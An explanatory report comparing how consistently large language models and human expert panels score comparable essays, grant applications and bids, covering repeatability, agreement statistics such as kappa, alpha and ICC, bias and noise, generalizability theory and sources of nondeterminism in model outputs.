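# How consistently AI scores comparable cases, compared with human expert panels

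## What it means to score comparable cases consistently

Universities, research funders and public buyers score written work to decide which students pass, which grant applications get funded and which bidders win contracts. Human experts have traditionally done this scoring. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do it too, because they can process a long text along with written criteria and return a number. In this report, an AI scorer is a large language model used in this way, and a panel is two or more human experts who score the same submission, separately or by discussion.

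People who dislike their score often want to know whether someone else's equally good work scored higher. They are asking about comparable cases, which are submissions that deserve the same score under the stated criteria because they are identical or differ only in ways the criteria don't cover.

### How models and panels arrive at a score

Setting up an AI scorer mostly means writing a prompt, the text that goes to the model with each submission. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who use models as judges, lists the usual parts: a role for the model, instructions, the criteria and their definitions, the submission, and the output format. The operator keeps this template fixed and changes only the submission. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), for instance, each model used a fixed template and returned one score per essay and per trait.

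A language model can mark scripts without first being trained on marked ones, which is much of its attraction. Older marking software learned from human-marked responses and then applied what it had learned mechanically. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, points out that a prompted model is given the mark scheme in the prompt, and the scheme never becomes part of the model. The older engines produce the same output every time they mark the same response. A language model may not, because it builds its answer by drawing each fragment of text from a weighted list of candidates.

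Human scoring varies between fields and does not always involve a panel. Williamson explains that exam markers using a points-based mark scheme find creditworthy elements and count them, while those using a levels-based scheme choose the description that best fits the answer and then an exact mark within that level. Before marking, examiners go through standardisation, which trains them to mark in line with the principal examiner. Most scripts then get only one marker because of time and cost, so researchers who want to study a panel have to arrange the extra marking themselves.

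Journals and research funders usually send a submission to several reviewers, who score it and write comments without conferring. An editor or committee then decides, and need not follow the average score.

In tendering, evaluators also have to agree on a score. The UK's Government Commercial Agency (GCA, 2022) tells public buyers to state their criteria in the tender documents and to explain what each score means, because a label such as "below par" is not enough. Evaluators work independently and score each bid against the criteria, not against other bids. A moderator from outside the scoring team then reviews the scores and helps the evaluators agree on a "consensus score".

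The human score in a comparison may be one examiner's mark, an average of independent reviews, or a number that several people agreed on in a meeting. The agreed number hides the most disagreement. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony says that when the boss gives an estimate first, everyone else drifts towards it, which conceals their initial disagreement. Comparisons between an AI scorer and a tender panel should therefore use the panel members' individual scores from before moderation.

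### Five questions in one word

Is such a scorer consistent? It depends what the person asking has in mind. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Tom Bramley, who listed eight words that people use when they discuss the quality of marking, "reliability" and "accuracy" among them, not always with a precise definition behind them. At least five questions are worth keeping apart:

- Does the same submission get the same score again under the same conditions? This is repeatability.
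- Does the score stay put when something irrelevant changes, such as the layout of the submission or the wording of the prompt? This is invariance.
- Do two different submissions that deserve the same score get the same score?
- Does the score match the panel's? This is agreement.
- Is it the right score, in the sense that it reflects the quality it is supposed to measure? This is validity.

Repeatability and invariance are the easy part of treating like cases alike, because hardly anyone will dispute that identical or nearly identical texts deserve the same score. Somebody will dispute whether two different essays do.

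Suppose a panel scores submissions, such as essays, grant applications or bids, out of 100. Its scores follow a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, so roughly two-thirds of submissions score between 55 and 75. The cut score, the score at which the outcome changes, is 60. A program that gives every submission 65 would be perfectly repeatable, and changes in layout or spelling would never affect its scores. It would give comparable submissions the same score, but it would do the same for submissions that aren't comparable. The program would be useless because its scores would carry no information about anyone's work. It would pass everyone, including the 31% or so whom the panel would have failed.

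*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models bunched their scores towards the centre of the scale. The effect can be mild. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a model placed 60.1% of 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test, in the medium band, while ETS, which owns the test, had placed 54.3% there. Still, a scorer that bunches its scores will look more even-handed than it is, because it separates fewer people.

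A model can also be repeatable but fail to be invariant. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models, most of them on repeatability as well as bias, in a task where the model picks the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored at least 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model unaffected by position would have split its verdicts evenly between the two positions. These two models departed from an even split by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points, respectively. Norman and colleagues observe that a model that always chose answer A would get a perfect repeatability score.

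A model can score consistently and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated its exact scores 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3% of the time, but LLaMA's scores were further from the human ratings. Both are small, old models, but *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found something similar when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored legal reasoning on European Court of Human Rights cases. The three models were consistent with one another, but their correlations with the average of three human annotators were only 0.16 to 0.33 (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). The study is small, and the annotators differed over exact scores, which may account for some of the gap between the models and the humans.

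People most often confuse agreement with validity. If a question has one correct answer, a mark for it is right or wrong. But an essay may have a range of legitimate marks, as Williamson notes, and its "definitive" mark is then just the one a senior examiner gave. Matching that mark shows agreement with the examiner. If a panel prefers long essays even though its criteria don't mention length, an AI scorer that picks up the same preference will agree with the panel more, but its scores will be less valid.

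### Bias and noise

Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias is the average error: a scorer who comes out 5 marks too low on average has a bias of −5. Noise is the scatter that remains, the unwanted variation in scores that should be the same. To see how they combine, write each error as the bias plus a leftover. The leftovers average zero by construction, so when one squares the errors and takes the mean, the cross-term drops out:

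mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Here the noise variance is the average of the squared leftovers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* (2021) with Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, relied heavily on this equation. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, he called bias and noise equivalent in the mathematics of accuracy.

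Bias and noise that contribute equally to mean squared error affect comparable cases differently. Suppose two submissions each deserve 62, the cut score is 60, and two scorers each have a mean squared error of 25. One scorer is always exactly 5 marks low, so both submissions get 57 and wrongly fail. The other has no bias, but its noise has a standard deviation of 5. Assuming independent, bell-shaped errors, each submission has about a 34% chance of failing with this scorer, and about 45% of the time one passes while the other fails. Adding 5 marks to every score would fully correct the biased scorer, but no fixed correction would help the noisy one.

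Noise can be measured without knowing the correct answer. Kahneman described to Nesterak a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to employees who do interchangeable work and measures how much their answers vary. Executives at one insurance company expected underwriters to differ by around 10%. In the audit, they differed by about 55%.

Bias is harder to measure, because it requires a true value to compare scores against. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes a caveat from *Noise* that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", where a true value is very hard to determine. Judging the quality of an essay or a bid is highly evaluative, so in practice the "bias" of an AI scorer nearly always means its distance from the judgments of a particular group of people.

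Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also divide noise by source. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their book to cancer treatment, gives the formula as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², with occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

Level noise comes from some scorers being stricter or more generous overall than others, a tendency that testing specialists call severity. Some examiners, for example, are hard on everyone. Models also differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest averaged 189 below it, a gap of 219 points on the same essays.

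Pattern noise is the variation that remains after allowing for each scorer's overall severity, such as when a scorer is unusually hard on one particular case. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, its stable form arises when people weigh the criteria differently. For example, one examiner may forgive weak grammar in a well-argued essay that another would mark down. Two models with the same average score can also disagree about a single essay, with one scoring it well above that average and the other well below.

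Occasion noise is variation in one scorer's judgments of the same case at different times. Kahneman's example in McKinsey Quarterly is a judge whose sentences vary with the temperature outside. The weather doesn't affect a model, but the random draw described above does. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked Qwen 3 three times which of two chatbot conversations was better, and got the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Fixed rules and the older marking engines keep producing the same judgments until somebody changes them. Sibony expected in 2021 that algorithms would eliminate noise in this way, but a language model that samples its answers does not.

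Sunkavalli ran every model three times on every essay, which makes it possible to separate the three kinds of noise. Their variances convert to standard deviations of about 64 points for level noise, 61 for stable pattern noise and 43 for occasion noise on the 1,000-point scale. An evaluator who only reran one model would see just the occasion noise and miss four-fifths of the noise variance.

These figures describe a pool of twelve models, but a university will probably use only one. Every candidate is then scored with the same severity, so what was level noise in the pool becomes bias at the university. It becomes noise again if the university switches models halfway through a cohort, or if the provider updates the model. Pattern noise remains even with a single model, because the model's quirks affect some candidates and not others.

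### Three ways to build comparable cases

Testing consistency requires submissions that deserve the same score, and a reason to believe they do. The available methods give less certainty about this when they use more realistic submissions.

The surest way to get comparable cases is to submit the same text again. Haldar and Hockenmaier did this with three models, keeping the prompt and settings fixed over three runs. On two of their tests, judging summaries and chatbot conversations, each model's agreement with itself ranged from about 0.27 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The method suits models better than people, because experts who recognise a case tend to repeat their earlier answer, as a passage quoted by Hai-Jew points out, whereas a model that starts afresh has no earlier answer to remember. But resubmission tests only repeatability. Zhu (2026),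 in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, lists repeated runs at one prompt as a tempting substitute for testing whether decisions depend on the wording of the instructions, which requires varying that wording.

Another method is to change only features that the criteria ignore. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered surface features such as typos, informal spelling and punctuation, left the content alone, and counted how often a model's choice flipped. The local models ran with random sampling switched off, so any flip had to come from the edits. With sampling on, an evaluator would have to subtract the flips that occur anyway. At a realistic intensity, colloquial edits changed 12.0% of a Llama model's decisions, while a GPT model's rate stayed near 2% for each single type of edit.

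Whether an edited case is still comparable to the original depends on the scoring criteria. Spelling is irrelevant to most bids for road repairs but relevant to an English exam, so changing only the spelling can produce comparable cases in the first setting but not the second. This kind of test also covers only the edits someone thought to make, and the two versions share nearly all their content, unlike applications from two different people.

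The remaining method is to take different submissions that a panel rated equal and check whether the AI scorer also rates them equal. This comes closest to what applicants care about, but every error the panel made carries over into the result. In the 100-mark example, if the panel's own scoring error has a standard deviation of 4, two submissions that it placed at 65 may deserve 62 and 68. A flawless scorer would still put such pairs about 4 marks apart on average, and an evaluator who took the panel's scores as the truth would count this difference against the scorer.

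The problem is worse towards the ends of the scale, because very high scores usually reflect some good luck and very low ones some bad luck. On the same assumptions, submissions the panel scored 85 deserve about 82 on average, and those it scored 45 deserve about 48. A flawless scorer would therefore look harsh on the submissions the panel scored highest and lenient on those it scored lowest. Sunkavalli faced this problem with the Brazilian essays, where the models averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth and 216 below it on the strongest.

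If each submission has two independent human scores, researchers can avoid this problem by sorting the submissions by one marker's scores and measuring the AI scorer against the other's. Sunkavalli did this on four sets of English-language essays that two trained markers had each scored. The squeeze towards the middle remained on two sets, was absent on a third, and reversed on the fourth. The effect is therefore real on some tests, but the Brazilian figures can only be upper bounds on its size.

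## Choosing the numbers that measure agreement

How well an AI scorer seems to agree with a panel depends heavily on the statistic used. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of legal search results on a four-point scale. GPT-4o gave the same rating as the humans 56% of the time. For the same ratings, Cohen's kappa was 0.35, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 and Gwet's AC2 was 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement on all three. A vendor could honestly quote any of these figures, so an evaluator needs to know how each is calculated and what it leaves out.

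### A hundred essays in three bands

Suppose a panel sorts 100 essays into low, middle and high bands, and an AI scorer then sorts the same essays. The rows below are the panel's bands and the columns are the AI's.

| | AI: low | AI: middle | AI: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: low | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Panel: middle | 2 | 66 | 2 | 70 |
| Panel: high | 0 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 7 | 85 | 8 | 100 |

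Exact agreement is the share of essays that the AI and the panel put in the same band, which is (5 + 66 + 6) / 100 = 77%. The panel put 70 essays in the middle band, so a program that rated every essay "middle" would reach 70%, only 7 points lower.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement two scorers would reach by chance if each assigned bands at random in the proportions they actually used. For these essays, pₑ = 0.15 × 0.07 + 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.6175, so κ = 0.1525 / 0.3825 = 0.40. The AI's agreement is therefore 40% of the way from chance to perfect. The program that calls everything "middle" gets a kappa of 0.

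Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one category dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two scorers who both use the same one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of cases by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found actual cases where models' raw agreement was high but their chance-corrected agreement was close to zero or negative.

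Pradhan and colleagues argue that the usual corrections lead to the opposite error because they subtract too much when ratings are lopsided. They prefer Gwet's AC2, whose chance term depends less on how common each category is. But no coefficient shows how well raters agree on the rare categories, which often determine the decision. If essays in the high band win a scholarship, this AI finds only 6 of the panel's 15 best essays. Readers can't work that out from 77% or 0.40, so an evaluator should publish the whole table alongside any coefficient.

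Ordinary kappa also treats a low essay marked "high" as no worse than a low essay marked "middle". The quadratic weighted form counts each disagreement by the square of its distance:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed mean squared distance) / (mean squared distance expected by chance)

All 23 disagreements in the table are one band apart, so the observed figure is 0.23. Chance would give 0.45, which makes the weighted kappa 1 − 0.23 / 0.45 = 0.49.

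Weighted kappa can be high even when an AI is consistently harsher or more lenient than the panel. For example, a panel might mark out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2 and no score above 9. An AI that always gives one mark more than the panel never agrees with it exactly, so its ordinary kappa is below zero. Its quadratic weighted kappa is 0.89, because one mark is small compared with the spread of the scores. But everyone the panel scored one mark below the cut score would pass with the AI's scores.

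Krippendorff's alpha follows the same pattern:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same submission, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores from the whole pool. Alpha depends on how the evaluator chooses to measure disagreement. For the hundred essays, it is 0.39 if all disagreements count equally and 0.49 if they are weighted by the squared distance between the scores. Alpha works with any number of scorers and with missing scores, so it suits a panel whose members each read only some of the submissions. But a single alpha for three people and an AI mixes the agreement among the people with their agreement with the AI, so the AI could be the odd one out without anyone noticing.

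### When the scores are numbers

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores, x and y, follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Correlation ignores severity because its formula subtracts each scorer's own average before comparing scores. An AI that marks every essay 20 points below the panel correlates perfectly with it. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, but on a 1,000-point scale Maverick marked an average of 40 points below those scores and Sonnet 189. All twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who looked only at correlation would have thought them nearly interchangeable.

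Rank correlations such as Spearman's also ignore severity, so they can help explain a low alpha. If two scorers differ only in severity, their rank correlation stays high while their alpha falls. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI in the German public sector, used this check on three models that scored the same 200 samples for each measure. On some measures, alpha was low and the rank correlations were almost exactly as low. The models therefore disagreed about which answers were better on those measures, and adjusting for severity would not have helped.

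The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can include severity or leave it out. It treats each score as an overall average plus an effect of the submission, an effect of the scorer and a leftover. There are two main versions:

consistency ICC = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₑ)

absolute-agreement ICC = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

In both formulas, σ²ₛ is the variance between submissions, σ²ᵣ is the variance in severity between scorers, and σ²ₑ is the remaining variance. The consistency version is enough if one scorer marks every candidate and only the ranking matters. The evaluator needs the absolute agreement version if the cut score is fixed or different candidates get different scorers, because severity then affects the outcome.

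Published studies do not always make clear whether their statistic measures consistency or absolute agreement. Kim, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, had two instructors and ChatGPT give marks out of 15 to 930 written answers from three university courses. They describe their statistic, ICC(3,1), as a measure of agreement, but that label conventionally means the consistency version. It was 0.819 for the two instructors, whose average marks differed by 0.65. The paper's other figures imply an absolute-agreement ICC of about 0.80, so the distinction made little difference here, though it would make a difference with twelve models 219 points apart.

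For the hundred essays, both versions of the ICC come to 0.49, the same as the weighted kappa and the squared-distance alpha. They match because they all compare squared disagreements with the overall spread of scores, so reporting three of them adds little to reporting one.

Both correlation and the ICC also depend on how varied the submissions are. Suppose a panel's scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, and its scoring error has a standard deviation of 4. The variance between submissions is then 100 − 16 = 84, and the reliability is 84 / 100 = 0.84. If the same panel scores a shortlist whose true quality has a standard deviation of only 5, the reliability falls to 25 / (25 + 16) = 0.61. The panel is equally accurate in both cases, but the shortlisted submissions are harder to tell apart. An ICC from a whole year group is therefore a poor guide to how a scorer will do on the finalists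 for a grant.

Bland–Altman limits avoid this problem by staying in marks. The evaluator subtracts the panel's score from the AI's for every submission, then takes the average difference and its spread:

limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall inside the limits. In Kim and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's total was on average only 0.1 marks below the instructors' average, but the limits ran from −4.2 to +4.0. ChatGPT could therefore give a student about four marks more or fewer than the instructors' average, on a 15-mark scale. Many readers will find that range easier to judge than an ICC of 0.763.

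The limits of agreement can mislead when the difference between the AI's and the panel's scores changes along the scale. An AI that scores weak work higher than the panel does, and strong work lower, may have an average difference of zero. Plotting the differences against the score usually reveals this, although chance error in the panel's scores can create a similar pattern.

### Why a panel's average flatters the AI

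Researchers often measure how well an AI scorer agrees with a panel's average, because the average is the best available estimate of the right score. They then compare the result with the agreement between two individual panel members. This favours the AI. The random errors of independent scorers partly cancel in the average, so anyone who is roughly right will agree better with the average than with one member.

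The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If ρ is the reliability of a single scorer, meaning the correlation between two members of the panel, the reliability of the average of k members is:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that if a single scorer's reliability is 0.30, the average of three scorers will have a reliability of 0.56, and the average of five 0.68. The formula assumes that the scorers are equally reliable and make independent errors. If they all favour long essays, averaging their scores won't remove that bias, however many scorers there are.

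Suppose an AI is exactly as good as a panel member, with a correlation of 0.30 with each of them. Its correlation with the average of k members is 0.30 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.30)), which is 0.41 for three members and 0.45 for five. A researcher who compared 0.45 with the 0.30 between members would wrongly conclude that the AI was better than the experts. An AI with a correlation of only 0.25 with each member would also appear better, because its correlation with the average of three would be 0.34.

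Kim and colleagues warn readers about the effect, which appears in their own results. On each of the five marking criteria, ChatGPT agreed better with the instructors' average than the instructors did with each other. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.724 between ChatGPT and the average, and 0.583 between the instructors. On "quality", the instructors did not agree at all (ICC −0.042), yet ChatGPT had an ICC of 0.537 with their average. The average of two unrelated sets of scores hardly represents a panel's view, and ChatGPT's scores were closer to one instructor's than to the other's.

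To compare the AI and the humans fairly, the evaluator holds out one panel member at a time. In a panel of three, the evaluator compares the AI with the average of Ana's and Ben's scores, then compares Carla with the same average, so neither has the advantage of a more reliable benchmark. The evaluator repeats this with Ana and then Ben held out, and averages the results. The panel members' scores should be recorded before any discussion, and if each person scored each case once, the AI should too.

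With two markers, this means comparing the AI with each of them separately. On the total score, ChatGPT's ICCs with the two instructors were 0.700 and 0.767, while the ICC between the instructors was 0.819. By this test, ChatGPT agreed with each instructor somewhat less than the instructors agreed with each other.

In a similar but larger study, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators and 54 models judged whether 1,994 chatbot answers matched a reference answer. The researchers averaged each model's kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' average kappa with each other, 0.801. The scores of 23 models fell within one standard deviation of the human figure, and 4 models scored above that range. However, that standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, and averaging each model's score over two prompts may have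 given the models a small advantage. Checking an answer against a reference is also easier than marking an essay.

The human baseline can also overstate how much people agree. MT-Bench is a set of questions on which people and models choose the better of two chatbots' answers or call a tie. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that humans had an accuracy of 0.827 on it but an alpha of only 0.478, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But accuracy here means matching the majority of the human votes, and people will often match a majority that includes their own vote, which probably accounts for much of the 0.827. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who collected the votes, found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that two people agreed only 63% to 67% of the time. If chance agreement is one third, that gives a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50, in line with the alpha.

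### Twenty-one models on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of these statistics on AI judges. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models from nine providers, over 118 runs on three benchmarks of paired answers. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

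Norman and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2026, with sampling randomness set to zero. The newest model had come out that March. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and limited it to a small budget in Google's Pro models. This made the models easier to compare, but people who use AI for serious marking would probably leave reasoning on, so the results may understate what the models can do.

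Seven of the models show the pattern. Test–retest reliability is the alpha between repeated runs. Position bias is the departure from an even split between the two positions, and it ranges from 0 to 0.5. Both measures come from MT-Bench.

| Model | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Test–retest | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
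| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.888 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

A model can do well on one of repeatability, freedom from position bias and agreement with people, and poorly on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, but MiniMax was much less repeatable and showed far less position bias, so measuring only one of the three would not have revealed the other two.

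Agreement did not carry over between benchmarks either. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The narrow range on MT-Bench is probably due as much to the human raters as to the models, since two humans reach a kappa of only about 0.45 to 0.50 there. A university that wants to know how an AI will mark its history essays therefore has to test it on that kind of essay.

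Norman and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the length of an answer and the verdict (at most about 0.01 for every model). They tried only one prompt template and caution against assuming the result holds for others.

### Why 85% agreement came out as 0.48

On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every model. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance correction. They put chance agreement at about one third, because there are three possible labels, and conclude that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

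A kappa of 0.48 doesn't follow from 85% agreement when chance agreement is one third. The correct kappa is (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%, which would require one label to dominate. The paper's claim that balanced labels raise chance agreement is also wrong, because balanced labels lower it.

Ties explain most of the remaining gap between exact match and kappa. Norman and colleagues' exact match leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while their kappa uses all three labels, so the two numbers cover different sets of pairs. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes without ties but only 66% with them. Their vote counts for the first round of questions imply that when either GPT-4 or a person called a tie, the other did so only about a third of the time. If chance agreement is one third, 66%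 agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly what Norman and colleagues found.

So of the gap of about 36 points, roughly 19 come from leaving out ties and 17 from correcting for chance. This split is approximate because Zheng and colleagues also left out GPT-4's own ties, and they counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. Leaving out ties also raised agreement in *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025), which tests models in Southeast Asian languages. GPT-4o agreed with people 91.3% of the time without ties and 64.9% with them.

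On the other two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench, the labels contain no ties, and chance correction accounts for nearly the whole gap between exact match and kappa. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half and kappa is twice the exact match minus 1, so the gap should equal the error rate. On RewardBench, the models' average error rate was 8.8% and the average gap was about 10 points. On JudgeBench, the average error rate was 20.9% and the average gap was about 24 points.

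Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa beside exact match is still sound, but evaluators should calculate both on the same pairs. They should be especially wary of dropping ties, which are pairs of answers that somebody judged equally good. Ties are comparable cases, so an agreement figure that leaves them out can't show whether the AI treats such cases alike.

### Measuring every source of variation at once

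Generalizability theory, which education researchers developed for human marking, lets an evaluator study repeatability, position bias and agreement in one design. Measuring them in separate experiments would make it hard to tell which matters most. Older methods combine all error into a single term, whereas generalizability theory estimates a separate variance for each source of error and for each combination of sources (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*).

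Suppose several scorers score every submission, with the material in more than one order and with several runs each time. The order might be that of two bids in a comparison or of the criteria in the prompt. The total variance then splits as follows:

total = σ²(submission) + σ²(scorer) + σ²(order) + σ²(submission × scorer) + σ²(submission × order) + σ²(scorer × order) + σ²(submission × scorer × order) + σ²(run)

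The scorer term is level noise, the submission × scorer term is stable pattern noise, and the run term is occasion noise. The scorer × order term would be large if, for example, one model gave higher scores when it read the strictest criterion last. With 100 submissions, three models, two orders and three runs, the design requires 1,800 scores, which models can produce easily but most panels could not.

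From these variances the evaluator can calculate two coefficients, which *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calls relative and absolute reliability. They parallel the two versions of the ICC:

relative = σ²(submission) / (σ²(submission) + relative error)

absolute = σ²(submission) / (σ²(submission) + absolute error)

Relative error includes the run term and every term that combines the submission with something else, since these can change the ranking. Absolute error also includes the scorer, order and scorer × order terms. The evaluator divides each error term by the number of scorers, orders or runs that the final score averages over. By changing those numbers, the evaluator can predict how reliable a different arrangement would be. Researchers call this a decision study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which applies the theory to chatbots' brand recommendations, notes that an ordinary ICC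 can't show whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both.

Sunkavalli's data on the Brazilian essays are a good example, although the design did not include order. Differences between essays and their topics account for 60% of the variance, level noise for 17%, stable pattern noise for 15% and occasion noise for 8%. For one run of one model from this pool, relative reliability is 0.72 and absolute reliability is 0.60. Averaging ten runs of that model would raise absolute reliability only to 0.65, whereas averaging one run from each of three models would raise it to 0.82.

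*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly found that the choice of model usually mattered most in its applications, and that further runs mattered much less.

A reliability coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing what its author counted as error. Nine of Sunkavalli's twelve models reached 0.80 with a single run when only differences between reruns counted as error. When differences between models also counted, the coefficient was 0.60 for the same essays and scores.

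The submission term captures whatever the scorers have in common, so a prejudice shared by all twelve models would count as a real difference between submissions and raise the reliability. The models' scores correlated with the human scores at only around 0.5, so the models may well share something that the human markers do not. Adding humans to the design helps, but estimates from a few people are imprecise. Song and colleagues had two human raters and seven AI raters score 120 Chinese-language texts by 30 students, and found the humans more reliable overall. But their estimate of how much human markers differ in severity rests on the difference between two people.

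## Testing whether the AI gives the same score twice

An evaluator can test repeatability before recruiting human markers, because the test needs only the AI scorer and a set of submissions. It makes sense to do this first because a scorer that gives the same essay 58 on Monday and 63 on Tuesday can't reliably treat two equally good essays alike, and its noise will make the results of every later test less precise.

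### Why an identical request can return a different score

The most obvious cause of differing scores is that a language model picks each fragment of its answer by a random draw. Suppose a model is about to write a score, and it gives "7" a probability of 60%, "8" 30% and "6" 10%. Ten identical requests will probably return a mixture of sevens and eights, perhaps with a six.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw value for each fragment, zᵢ, by the temperature T before turning the values into probabilities:

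pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities in the example stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. At 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0, the software always takes the most likely fragment, so in theory the model should give a 7 every time.

The output can still vary at temperature 0 because computers round numbers as they calculate, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which fragment the model picks when two are almost equally likely, so a score can depend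 on how busy the service is.

Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 word fragments, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. This slowed the model down. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without it. An organisation that runs its own model can choose to accept slower answers in return for consistency, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to make the change.

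Small differences between runs can grow when a model reasons in writing before it gives a score. If one run begins by praising an essay's structure and another by criticising its evidence, the reasoning and score that follow build on different openings.

Many current reasoning models also don't let users set the temperature, so users can't follow the common advice to set it to 0. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature except the default, and that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, includes a user's table in which OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept temperature settings either.

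The same request may also reach a different model next month, because some model names point to whichever version is newest. A fixed model ID prevents this, but the provider can still change its hardware or software, which may alter the rounding in the model's calculations.

### How to run the test

The evaluator should hold constant and record everything that could affect the score: the model ID, the platform, the full prompt, the criteria, the temperature if the model accepts one, and the amount of reasoning. Default settings can differ between models. Claude Opus 4.8 reasons only when the request asks for it, but Opus 5 reasons by default, so a university that changed only the model ID from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could also turn reasoning on.

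The model's full replies are also worth keeping. Lau (2026) found in *Same Input, Different Scores* that models sometimes departed from the required format, which led the software to extract wrong or invalid scores. Such an error would affect a candidate just as much as a change in the model's score.

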